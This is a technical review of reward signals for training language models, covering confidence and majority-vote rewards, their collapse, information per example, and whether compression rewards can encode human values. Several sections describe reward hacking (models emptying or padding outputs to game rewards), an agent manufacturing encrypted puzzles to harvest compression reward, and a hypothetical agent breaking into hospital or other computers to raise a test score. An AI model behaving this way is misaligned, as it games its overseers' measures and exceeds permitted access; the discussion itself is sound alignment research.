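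The other assumption, a stable majority, is plausible when the vote includes many attempts. He and colleagues tested it on four maths problems with 1,024 attempts each. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps. However, their ordinary training used only eight attempts. If one answer has a probability of 40% and another 35%, the less likely one will often win a vote of eight, so training could settle on either.

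The theorem also treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all questions, so training on one question can improve or worsen its answers to others.

### From early gains to collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three competitions. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on true answers. Later, the share of attempts agreeing with the majority kept rising while accuracy fell, a clear case of reward hacking. They also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts across five confidence rewards. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

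The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole output taught the model to write very short answers, because that probability shrinks with every additional token. Rewards that average entropy or log-probability over tokens led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so padding the text doesn't directly increase the reward.

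To see whether training corrected mistakes, He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability of its output as the reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

They also trained the model on six problems for which its most confident attempts were mostly wrong, one problem at a time, and found that it learned to solve two others. But those two were unusually favourable tests, because the model's confident attempts at them were already mostly correct. Training on them directly had also taken the model from wrong to right on both.

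Small datasets avoided the collapse. Over 600 steps, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but failed with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that the model learns isolated answers from a small set, without changing its general behaviour. After training on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, about half the value with 512 problems. Another likely reason is that GRPO has nothing left to reinforce once all attempts at every problem agree. The finding helps explain why TTRL and RENT worked well when trained on test sets of a few dozen or a few hundred questions.

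The time to collapse varied between models. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, while a version of the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning remained stable. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. He and colleagues propose using the collapse step to choose which model to train, which takes 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say this test doesn't need true answers, but they define collapse as the step at which the accuracy of the rewards drops below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires true answers.

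### Where the early gains come from

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found an even shorter period of improvement. They trained several pretrained Qwen models on entropy, log-probability and self-certainty rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, such as giving the answer in the requested form, and models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little. As training continued, the models used fewer words like "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in an argument.

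RENT improved such models, but it trained on small test sets, where collapse is less of a risk, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to.

He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which a model's majority answer was nearly always wrong, then trained the model to agree with itself even more. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were correct, yet the model's scores on two competitions had improved. It cannot have learned correct answers from those rewards, but it may have learned to finish its work and commit to an answer, which would help on any test.

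### Random rewards and remembered questions

A gain in accuracy is poor evidence that a reward contains useful information if wrong rewards can also raise accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* describes an extreme case in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on true answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

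Random rewards should cancel out on average, but GRPO's limit on each update can introduce a bias. Suppose the limit is a 20% change and a token has a probability of 0.9. The limit stops decreases at 0.72, but it would stop increases only at 1.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the limit blocks only decreases. Random rewards may therefore make likely tokens even more likely, which is another form of sharpening. In this account, Qwen benefits because it already tends to reason in a code-like style, which works well on these problems.

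In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation: Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen did not reproduce the rest of any problem word for word and answered only 2% correctly.

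Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Only true rewards reliably improved Qwen on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. The untrained model also scored much higher on MATH-500 without the chat format used in training and testing, so they concluded that much of the apparent gain on that benchmark came from adapting to the format.

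The evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500 is very strong. It is less certain that memorisation explains the effect of random rewards. Long calculations with decimals differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model, so a habit that helps with one might not help with the other.

*Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open. It cites a third group of researchers who think the bias from limiting updates is too small to matter and found gains in some models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes made reasoning worse. Results from older Qwen models on MATH-500 are weak evidence for a new reward unless the researchers also test a random one. TTRL's 15-point gain on Llama-3.1-8B is more convincing, because that model had memorised little of the test.

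### Making the vote harder to fool

Much of the later work tries to prevent wrong majorities from reinforcing themselves. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains votes in each round, and uses external tools to check answers before they count. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and labels some answers as wrong to narrow the search. Neither approach establishes in general when a majority can be trusted. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) states that a formal framework for this is still missing.

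*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) instead has two models attempt the same question and rewards each for matching the other's majority answer. The models share no weights, so neither can directly reinforce its own mistakes.

Their theory covers a question with one right and one wrong answer. Let p be the probability that a model gives the right one. When the model learns from its own votes, p goes to 1 if it starts above 0.5 and to 0 if it starts below. When models A and B learn from each other at the same rate, both converge to the right answer if p_A + p_B starts above 1 and to the wrong one if it starts below.

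Suppose model A is right 90% of the time on algebra and 20% on geometry, and model B is the reverse. Trained alone, each would end up right on one subject and wrong on the other, but trained together they would get both right, because 0.9 + 0.2 exceeds 1. By the same theorem, training together can also hurt. If A starts at 60% and B at 30%, the sum is below 1, so A ends up with the wrong answer even though it would have reached the right one alone. Co-RL therefore helps only when each model's strengths outweigh the other's weaknesses, which differences between the models don't guarantee.

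Yang, Bian and colleagues trained pairs consisting of one Qwen and one Llama model on maths problems, with the questions reworded for one of the two. These are average scores on seven tests of mathematics, programming and science:

| Model | No training | TTRL | Co-RL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
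| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

The leads over TTRL were modest, especially for Llama, but Co-RL was much more stable. In one long comparison, TTRL collapsed late in training, and both models trained with Co-RL finished about 22 points ahead of it on MATH-500. Across twelve runs, lower agreement between the two models went with larger gains over TTRL. Models from the same family ended up agreeing on 79.8% of majority answers, compared with 68.4% for models from different families and 60.4% for different families with reworded questions.

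Co-RL uses no answer key, but each model does receive outside information. Some comes from a second developer's model, which learned from different text and, in Llama's case, from further training to follow instructions. Some comes from DeepSeek-R1, which reworded the questions. Co-RL is therefore consistent with the sharpening argument, which is only that a model can't get new information from itself. Because it relies on outside information, Co-RL needs models that make different mistakes, and two models trained on much the same text may make many of the same ones.

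### A stricter test of confidence

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, still derive the reward from a single model but make it harder to earn. They first repeated Intuitor's training on three models, all of which improved early and then declined. In two of them, validation accuracy fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising.

Averaging self-certainty over a whole response may hide too much, because many trivial tokens can raise the average even if the model was unsure at the steps that matter. In an experiment that rewarded only the most certain tenth of tokens, accuracy rose quickly and then fell sharply. Rewarding the least certain tenth instead let the model keep more of its early gain.

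Their method, SIF, sorts the tokens of each response from most to least certain and averages their self-certainty in several windows. One response beats another if it has the higher average in enough of the windows. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other responses to the same question, and 0 otherwise. SIF excludes responses that are too short, so the model can't earn a reward just by making its responses very short.

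These are average scores on 12 tests of mathematics and science:

| Model | No training | Intuitor | TTRL | SIF | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

The comparison is harder on SIF in one respect, because its scores come from the end of training, while the other methods' come from whichever saved version did best on validation problems. SIF beat Intuitor on every model, so it clearly delays the decline. It even beat rewards based on true answers on the two Qwen models, but earlier results with random rewards are a reason for caution there. On Llama, SIF scored lower than TTRL.

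SIF measures confidence more carefully, but it still cannot detect an error when the model is confident at every step. If every response to a question contains the same error, the most consistently confident one can receive the reward.

He and colleagues see more promise in tasks where checking is easier than solving. They had a model combine given numbers to reach a target and then judge its own solutions. These judgements became less accurate at around step 200, as the model learned to produce wrong solutions that it would accept, but their accuracy then recovered while the model's true success rate kept rising. They call this reward external, although the judge is the model itself. It worked better than confidence because checking whether an expression equals 24, say, takes a new calculation, which can show that the expression is wrong even if the model was confident when it wrote it.

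### Rewards for shorter reasoning

Some researchers use "compression" for training that makes a model's reasoning shorter. Such training shortens the model's own output, not the encoding of an existing text, so the model can succeed just by leaving things out.

Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, studied two such rewards without any check on correctness. For an output of T tokens they are

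r(y) = −T/T_max and r(y) = −Σ H(pₜ)

where T_max is the maximum length. The first charges for every token. The second adds up the entropy instead of averaging it as RENT does, so it charges for length and uncertainty together. Its average is also the expected code length of the model's own output, with the sign reversed. An empty output earns the highest possible score under both.

When responses were limited to about 4,096 tokens, a little of this pressure toward shorter responses improved accuracy substantially. Qwen3-8B initially hit the limit on 98.3% of its attempts at the 2024 AIME. At the best point of training with the length penalty, it hit the limit on 47.1% of attempts, and its accuracy had risen from 1.25% to 42.9%. The model could evidently solve many of these problems already but had been cut off before answering. Zhang, Cheng and Chu needed the true answers to find the best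 point in training, so the procedure as a whole did rely on labels.

Training then destroyed the models' ability. A smaller model with a limit of about 16,000 tokens shows the sequence:

| Step | Average length in tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,310 | 25.3 |
| 65 | 8,015 | 25.5 |
| 85 | 4,195 | 18.0 |
| 90 | 954 | 8.3 |
| 125 | 0 | 0 |

Models that were better at mathematics generally lasted longer before collapsing. These runs had no KL penalty. Adding one might have slowed the collapse, but He and colleagues found that tuning the penalty only postponed the failure of other confidence rewards.

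As a control, Zhang, Cheng and Chu shuffled the length rewards among the responses, so that a long response could receive the reward of a short one. Accuracy still rose briefly before collapsing. The reward for brevity therefore can't fully explain even the early gain, just as information about the answers can't explain the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. A length penalty is safer when the reward also depends on success, as in ReuseRL.

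## The signals compared by information, gradient and optimum

Pretraining, human feedback, corpus-based rewards and confidence rewards all change the same weights. They differ in how much outside information they supply, how they turn it into an update, and what behaviour training would reach if it ran long enough. Two methods can use the same text and produce models that behave differently.

### Bits per example

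A person who compares two answers picks one of two options, which takes at most 1 bit to record. A program that marks an attempt right or wrong also supplies at most 1 bit, and less if the result is predictable. If a fraction p of attempts pass, the average information per result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information if half the attempts pass. If 10% pass, a success carries 3.32 bits because it is rare, but a failure carries only 0.15, so the average is 0.47 bits. If 1% pass, the average is 0.08 bits.

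Pretraining on text gives a model far more information per token than reinforcement learning does. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that a token gives an untrained model up to 16 bits. The figure falls to about 11 once the model knows how common each token is, and is about 3 for most of pretraining. At that rate, a 200-token passage provides about 600 bits. In reinforcement learning on long tasks, a model may need to generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning to gain one bit, or a million tokens if it works as an agent.

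According to Analytics India Magazine, the computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar contrast in 2016 when he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, put the information provided at a few bits for some samples in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions of bits per sample in self-supervised learning that predicts video frames.

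If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small number of weights should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this by freezing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and training only a small add-on, a method called LoRA. About 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each gave at most 320,000 bits. Training the smallest add-on, which had 3 million weights, worked as well as training all 8 billion weights of the model. In supervised training, small add-ons fell behind when they ran out of capacity. These results fit the argument but don't prove it, because a small add-on would also be enough if the model already had the ability and only had to learn to use it.

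By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million attempts, about as much information as 1.8 million tokens of text at 3 bits each. This limit is too high, because a program checks every attempt at a problem against the same answer, and the results can't provide more information than that answer contains. An AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so the results for one AIME problem provide at most about 10 bits, however many attempts the model makes.

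The same limit applies to corpus-based rewards. RLP's 16 rewards at each position all depend on the same real token, so together they carry no more information than that token, however many decimal places each reward has. Its shorter runs computed rewards for about 100,000 tokens, which supplied roughly 300,000 bits, almost the same as Thinking Machines' run with an answer key. Pretraining on all 170 million tokens of the same text would have supplied about 500 million bits, more than a thousand times as much.

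In RLHF, the reward model can score millions of outputs, but it is trained on a limited number of human choices. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures how many bits a reward function reveals about what its designer wants, and shows that this number cannot exceed the length of the message the designer sends. At one bit each, the choices in 100,000 comparisons fit into 12.5 kilobytes. But a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it may also contain information about people's preferences from its pretraining text.

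A confidence reward supplies no outside bits beyond those in the prompts.

### What the bits are about

These counts treat every bit as equally useful. Whether an author writes "doctor" or "physician" can take a full bit to encode, as much as a verdict on whether an answer recommends a dangerous dose. Ord accepts this point, citing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board as an example. LeCun proposes in the same talk that models predict an abstract description of the next frame, which can leave out irrelevant details.

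Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops the reply most fully. Millidge argues that pretraining supplies far more bits than reinforcement learning, but most of them are noise for any particular task, while the few bits from reinforcement learning are all relevant to it. Millidge uses this to explain why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. It also explains why reinforcement learning needs a strong pretrained model, since a few bits are enough to make a small, precise change but not to teach a language from scratch.

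Fast improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because confidence rewards have also raised scores within about 20 steps without any information about the answers. Millidge acknowledges that the single bit isn't purely about the task, since an attempt can fail because the model didn't put its answer in a box. He also assumes that the reward is exactly right, which is a large assumption for human feedback. His main point, that a thousand times as many bits need not be a thousand times as useful, still seems correct.

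Relevant bits may also be scarce. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless that objective contains an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. Their agent knows its environment and finds the best possible strategy for its objective, which is far from how current models work. The result still illustrates why the total number of bits is a poor measure. More text about chemistry would make such an agent more capable without making its objective any safer, unless the text also included information about what people want.

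### One objective, two gradients

The source of the information doesn't determine how it reaches the weights. Suppose a model writes a thought z and then predicts a real text x. A natural objective is the average log-probability of the text:

J = E_z[log p(x|z)] = Σ π(z) log p(x|z)

The weights affect both π(z), the chance that the model writes each thought, and p(x|z), the probability it gives the text afterwards. The product rule therefore produces two sums:

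∇J = Σ log p(x|z) ∇π(z) + Σ π(z) ∇log p(x|z)

Since ∇π(z) equals π(z) ∇log π(z), both are averages over thoughts that the model samples:

∇J = E_z[ log p(x|z) ∇log π(z) + ∇log p(x|z) ]

The first term is a policy gradient with log p(x|z) as the reward, and it changes which thoughts the model writes. The second is the pretraining gradient with the thought in context, and it changes how the model predicts the text that follows the thought.

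For example, suppose the model writes thoughts A and B equally often, and gives the real next word a probability of 1/2 after A and 1/16 after B. J is then −2.5 bits. Updating through the first term might make the model write A 60% of the time, which raises J to −2.2. Updating through the second might keep A and B equally likely but raise the probability of the real next word after B to 1/8, which raises J to −2.

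*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced JEPO, points out that without a thought only the second term remains, and training becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the text. In RLP, Hatamizadeh and colleagues instead remove the second term by treating the reward as a constant. Self-supervised training and reinforcement learning can therefore share one objective and differ only in what they update.

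Developers can also choose a mixture. Tang, Wang and colleagues multiplied the second term by a weight and found that values between 0 and 0.01 tended to work for short maths answers, while longer texts needed about 1. This agrees with a later result from Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who found that on long proofs, thoughts nearly vanished and fine-tuning on the text produced the improvement.

J slightly understates how well the model predicts. In the example, the word's probability is the average of 1/2 and 1/16, or 0.28, which corresponds to 1.83 bits rather than J's 2.5. The difference of 0.67 bits is the KL divergence between the distribution of thoughts the model writes and the distribution given the word, which is 89% A and 11% B. JEPO's group score narrows this gap.

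Human feedback can also update the weights through either a policy gradient, as in standard RLHF, or a directly differentiated loss, as in DPO. A confidence signal doesn't require reinforcement learning either, because the entropy of a next-token distribution is a differentiable function of the weights.

### One loss for every stage

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, write all the usual stages of training as one loss:

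L = −E[log π(y|x)]

Here x is a prompt and y is a target output. The three training methods differ only in where these pairs come from. In pretraining, x is empty and y is existing text. In supervised fine-tuning, y is a demonstration. In reinforcement learning, y is one of the model's own successful outputs.

The last case works because the gradient of log s, where s is the probability that the model's output passes the check, is the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the passing outputs. This is also the gradient for fine-tuning on those outputs. If the model solves 17 × 24 correctly in one of four attempts, this method gives the correct solution a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 0. Averaging over the four attempts then gives the same update as fine-tuning on the correct solution alone.

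A basic policy gradient has the same targets but weights each prompt by s, so a problem the model solves half the time counts five times as much as one it solves a tenth of the time.

This equivalence weakens part of Millidge's argument. He reports that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful outputs works less well than policy gradients, and he attributes this to noise from predicting every token. But if the model generates fresh samples at each step, both methods raise the probability of the same tokens in the same outputs. The difference must have another cause, such as reusing outdated samples or ignoring failed attempts, which a baseline would use to reduce noise. Both methods get their information about the task from the choice of which outputs to reinforce.

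A single loss does not determine that choice, because it can fit outputs that pass a test, outputs that a reward model rates highly or outputs that agree with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. Corpus-based rewards can also supply a target. If the reward for a thought is the probability of the real text, Song and colleagues' formula for graded rewards gives the hindsight mixture from the example, 89% A and 11% B. Their formulas cover rewards between 0 and 1, so an information-gain reward, which can be negative, would need rescaling first.

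How much of each source to use is also an open question. Song and colleagues trained models with 124 million and 760 million weights. On reasoning puzzles, models trained on the best overlapping mixtures ended up more accurate than those trained in separate stages, although separate stages did better at some intermediate computing budgets. Adding pretraining text during reinforcement learning improved prediction of such text but lowered reasoning accuracy in most comparisons. Training can optimize for both targets at once, but someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

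### Where each signal leads

The signals are easiest to tell apart when the popular answer is wrong. Suppose 60% of the texts on a topic repeat a misconception, 40% state the correct fact, and nothing in the context indicates which kind comes next.

In pretraining, the average code length equals the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence from the text's distribution to the model's. This length is lowest when the two distributions match, so if the text repeats a misconception 60% of the time, the ideal model does too. If that model then learns from the majority vote among its own answers, it moves towards repeating the misconception every time.

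The effect of human feedback depends on which answer the annotators prefer. If 75% of them prefer the correct answer, the exact RLHF solution with β = 1 multiplies that answer's odds by 3, which raises its share from 40% to 67%. With β = 0.1, its share exceeds 99.9%. If most annotators believe the misconception, training makes the correct answer rarer.

A log-probability reward on the same texts favours thoughts that lead the model to expect both versions in realistic proportions. If the context did contain clues, a useful thought would identify what kind of author was writing, without having to work out which author was right. An exact-match reward favours always guessing the misconception. It therefore leads to the same answer as majority voting, even though it uses outside information from the corpus and majority voting doesn't.

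Likelihood rewards do not favor thinking for its own sake. A thought can only help the model work out what the context already implies, and if the model can do this equally well without writing anything, an empty thought gets the same reward.

These are the end points of unlimited training of a model flexible enough to reach them. Real training stops much earlier, so a confidence reward can be useful for a while even though its end point is poor.

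| Signal | Outside information | Route to the weights | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 3 bits per token for most of training | Gradient of the text's log-probability | The distribution of the text |
| RLHF | At most 1 bit per comparison | Direct fitting of a reward model, then a policy gradient on outputs | Outputs that the reward model scores highly, within the KL penalty |
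| Corpus-based rewards | At most what the scored text contains; at most 1 bit per attempt if the reward is pass/fail | Policy gradient on thoughts or predictions, sometimes with the pretraining gradient added | Thoughts that help the model predict the text |
| Confidence rewards | None beyond the prompts | Policy gradient on outputs | The model's own initial favourites |

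## Whether a compression reward can stand in for human values

A reward for predicting human writing might seem to supply human values for free, because people's values shape so much of what they write. The argument has four steps:

1. Human writing contains a great deal of information about what people value.
2. A model cannot compress that writing well without using this information.
3. A model trained to compress human writing will therefore come to know what people value.
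4. It will then act on those values.

If all four steps held, developers would not need annotators, who have biases, or a written list of principles. The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth does not follow from them.

### What a good compressor has to know

People write about values directly in laws, sermons and advice columns, and indirectly when they complain, apologise or thank someone. A model must learn something about these values to predict ordinary sentences. Suppose that in a story, Anna's brother has been reading her diary, and the next word describes how she felt. A model that has learned how people feel about privacy might give "furious" a probability of 1/4, while a model that has learned only which words describe feelings might give it 1/64 and so need 4 more bits to encode it.

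The number of bits saved is a poor guide to how much a value matters. British spelling affects far more sentences than the question of when a doctor may lie to a dying patient, so a model with limited capacity would probably learn the spelling first. Text is also an uneven record of what people want, because some people write much more than others and people rarely write down wishes that seem too obvious to state. The third step is therefore safer for common values than for hard cases.

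Current models can evidently predict much of what people approve of, since developers use them to judge helpfulness and safety. Part of that ability comes from training on human feedback, but much of it must come from pretraining on text.

### From knowing to acting

Suppose a letter of condolence and a blackmail letter each take 300 bits to encode. Before predicting each letter, the model writes a thought about what the author wants the reader to feel. This cuts each code length to 260 bits, so the reward is 40 bits in both cases. To earn the reward for the blackmail letter, the model had to work out what the victim feared most. This is knowledge of what someone values, and it is equally useful for helping or harming that person.

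The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalizes this point, holding that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The fourth step has a gap even if one doesn't fully accept the thesis, because a compression reward does not depend on what the model would do with its knowledge.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training as selection among actions, based on how often each action earns a reward in each situation. If an automated scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task, it rewards completion even when people would want the agent to stop. A program that measures code length has the same limitation, because it gives the same score to a thought about a rescue and an equally useful thought about a fraud.

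A weaker version of the fourth step is easier to defend. Most published writing is fairly civil, so a model that continues text in a typical way will often behave decently. But decent people also resent being replaced, and a model that imitates them faithfully would reproduce that resentment. A commenter in *Absolute Zero*, a forum discussion of a system that sets its own programming tasks, distinguishes acting as people want to act from treating people as they want to be treated. If a person wants coffee, the AI should bring them one rather than get one for itself.

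### Science, art and encrypted zeros

Schmidhuber's curious agent earns a reward when it learns to compress its own observations better, so it does not need human writing. *Driven by Compression Progress* presents science and art as by-products of this drive. Newton's law of gravity, for example, shortens the description of many falling apples. Einstein's theory shortens it further by explaining observations that deviate from Newton's predictions.

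Schmidhuber spoke about the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, in a talk billed as giving the principle behind curiosity, creativity, art, science, music and humour (The New Atlantis, 2009). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, recounts in *Unforeseen maximum* that Schmidhuber had proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI. During the questions, Yudkowsky objected that an agent with this goal would instead build devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros with random secret keys and then reveal the keys to it.

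Suppose such a device encrypts a million zeros with a 128-bit key. Without the key, the agent cannot in practice distinguish the result from coin tosses, so storing it takes a million bits. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the stream with the key and an instruction to encrypt a million zeros. If that takes 10,000 bits, including the encryption program, the agent saves 990,000 bits. The process can then repeat with a new key, so the device could supply a new regularity every second, while a scientist may need years to find one.

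The agent encodes the same history in fewer bits than before, which is what Schmidhuber's formula rewards, so it has not tampered with the measurement. The formula compares two compressors on the same data, so the agent gains 990,000 bits when the key appears but loses nothing when the encrypted stream first lengthens its history. If that increase were subtracted from the reward, the puzzles would no longer earn a net gain. But the subtraction would also penalise every other observation the agent could not already predict, so the agent would do best to sit in the dark, where it can predict what it will observe.

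The objection to a compression reward does not depend on encryption. Many practical learners, including neural networks, would probably not learn to run a cipher even if they had the key. But a device could instead produce endless new patterns of whatever kind the learner picks up fastest, and these would be as worthless to people as the encrypted zeros.

Yudkowsky also argues that a designer might miss this option because people tend to look for actions that both serve the stated goal and seem normal and good. They therefore think of doing science before they think of encrypting zeros. Early tests might not reveal the problem either. An agent in a small simulated room could explore just as its designers hoped, because the room contains nothing to build a puzzle machine from.

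*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) raises two further problems. The first, which Looks credits to Rayhawk, is that some things that count as interesting under Schmidhuber's definition do not interest people. Pseudorandom numbers are an example. Like the digits of π, they can be generated by a short program. Finding that program would bring a large reward, but most people would not care about the numbers before or after the discovery.

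The second problem is timing. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A after a delay D feels worth roughly A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. With k = 1 per month, someone prefers 50 now to 100 in two months, because the delayed 100 feels worth only 33. Yet the same person prefers 100 in fourteen months, which feels worth 6.7, to 50 in twelve, which feels worth 3.8. Looks argues that this impatience gives people an extra preference for rewards that are structured to keep them from being satisfied too soon, and that this preference often overrides the desire for compression progress. A serial that releases one chapter a week might appeal for this reason. Because the argument is about human psychology, it weakens Schmidhuber's account of art more than it adds to the danger of the encrypted zeros.

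Schmidhuber's written proposal is more modest than the one Yudkowsky recalls. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the real goal of many systems is to solve external problems, and he recommends curiosity as an aid when rewards for solving them are rare. His notion of beauty also excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, or of a song that someone associates with a first kiss, so even by his account compression progress does not explain everything people enjoy. His measure of beauty would be an unpleasant guide to how to treat people, because it rates a face as more beautiful the closer it is to faces the observer already knows.

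*Complexity of value* makes the broader case against goals with short definitions. It cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth wanting for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, love and freedom, and argues that nobody could express the list in a page of computer code. Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, therefore recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as a starting point for further reflection.

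This argument works better against Schmidhuber's formula than against a reward based on human writing. Schmidhuber's formula fits on one line, and the agent's observations need not contain anything about what people want. A large collection of books contains a great deal about what people want, but it also contains the values of blackmailers, and a formula that only measures prediction does not favour one set of values over the other.

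### Taking the data out of the agent's hands

The encryption strategy works only if the agent can influence the data used to calculate its reward. If the reward measures progress on a fixed hidden test, as Mittal and Gupta propose, an agent that decrypts its own puzzles gets no better at predicting the test and earns no reward. RPT and RLP have similar protection because developers choose the documents before training begins.

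A hidden test still doesn't specify how the agent should acquire its knowledge. If the test consists of patients' medical histories, the agent could improve its score by studying textbooks or by breaking into a hospital's computers to read similar records, and the break-in might well help more. Taking over other people's computers to train for longer could also help. Any rule against these actions would have to come from outside the test.

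These dangers are unlikely when developers use compression only to train a reasoning skill. RLP's thoughts have no effect outside training, the runs are short, and developers can use other rewards afterwards to teach the model how to treat people. The encryption objection does not apply here. The argument about knowing and acting still matters, but less, because a reward for one skill does not have to capture all human values.

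The objections apply in full when compression is the goal of a system that acts in the world and chooses what it observes. The two uses could merge in a system that directs its own training. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe identifying tasks and data with potential for progress as a bottleneck to building recursively self-improving systems. If such a system could also create its own tasks, the ease of generating artificial puzzles would become a practical problem.

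### Traits that nobody rewarded

Training a narrow skill can also change a model's wider behaviour, because reinforcement learning tends to strengthen whatever accompanies high scores. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring these pressures, and tests it on several training pipelines. The framework is meant to help developers find the cause of a misaligned trait and address it directly.

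A simple calculation shows how a reward can select a trait without mentioning it. Suppose a share q of the model's outputs have the trait. Their average reward is m₁, and the average for the other outputs is m₀. If an update multiplies each output's probability by exp(εr), for a small ε, and rescales, the share changes by approximately

Δq = ε q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)

A model might learn to predict web pages, many of them advertisements, and in 20% of its thoughts take the advertiser's point of view and plan how to persuade the reader. If these thoughts save half a bit more than the others on average, and ε is 0.1, the first update raises their share from 20% to about 20.8%. If the difference in reward stays the same, the share reaches about 75% after 50 updates. The developers wanted better predictions and never rewarded persuasion as such. Whether the model would then try to persuade its users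 depends on how far the habit carries over.

As with sycophancy under RLHF, training cannot amplify a trait that never appears. For the same difference in reward, a trait present in 20% of outputs initially gains share about 16 times as fast as one present in 1%. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, studies such "rich-get-richer" effects. Geodesic is interested in the alignment-related properties a model already has when heavy reinforcement learning begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a related dependence in reasoning, where reinforcement learning matched different problems with different strategies already in the pretraining data.

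The calculation ignores that all of a model's outputs depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one can change many others. A comment on *Physics of RL* suggests that this could favour very general patterns, such as seeking reward for its own sake, when a model trains on many kinds of task. It adds that some motivations may spread because they help the model improve quickly, even if they earn little reward at first.

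The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In an earlier project, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of RLVR and fine-tuned them on synthetic documents describing what the model's grader likes and what another authority, such as users or the law, likes. The researchers then tracked whom the model preferred to please as RLVR progressed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the reward-seeking effect with the open model Olmo 3 but did not find it. Both projects studied rewards for checkable answers. The main tests of RPT and RLP covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, so they don't show which other traits a reward for prediction might strengthen.

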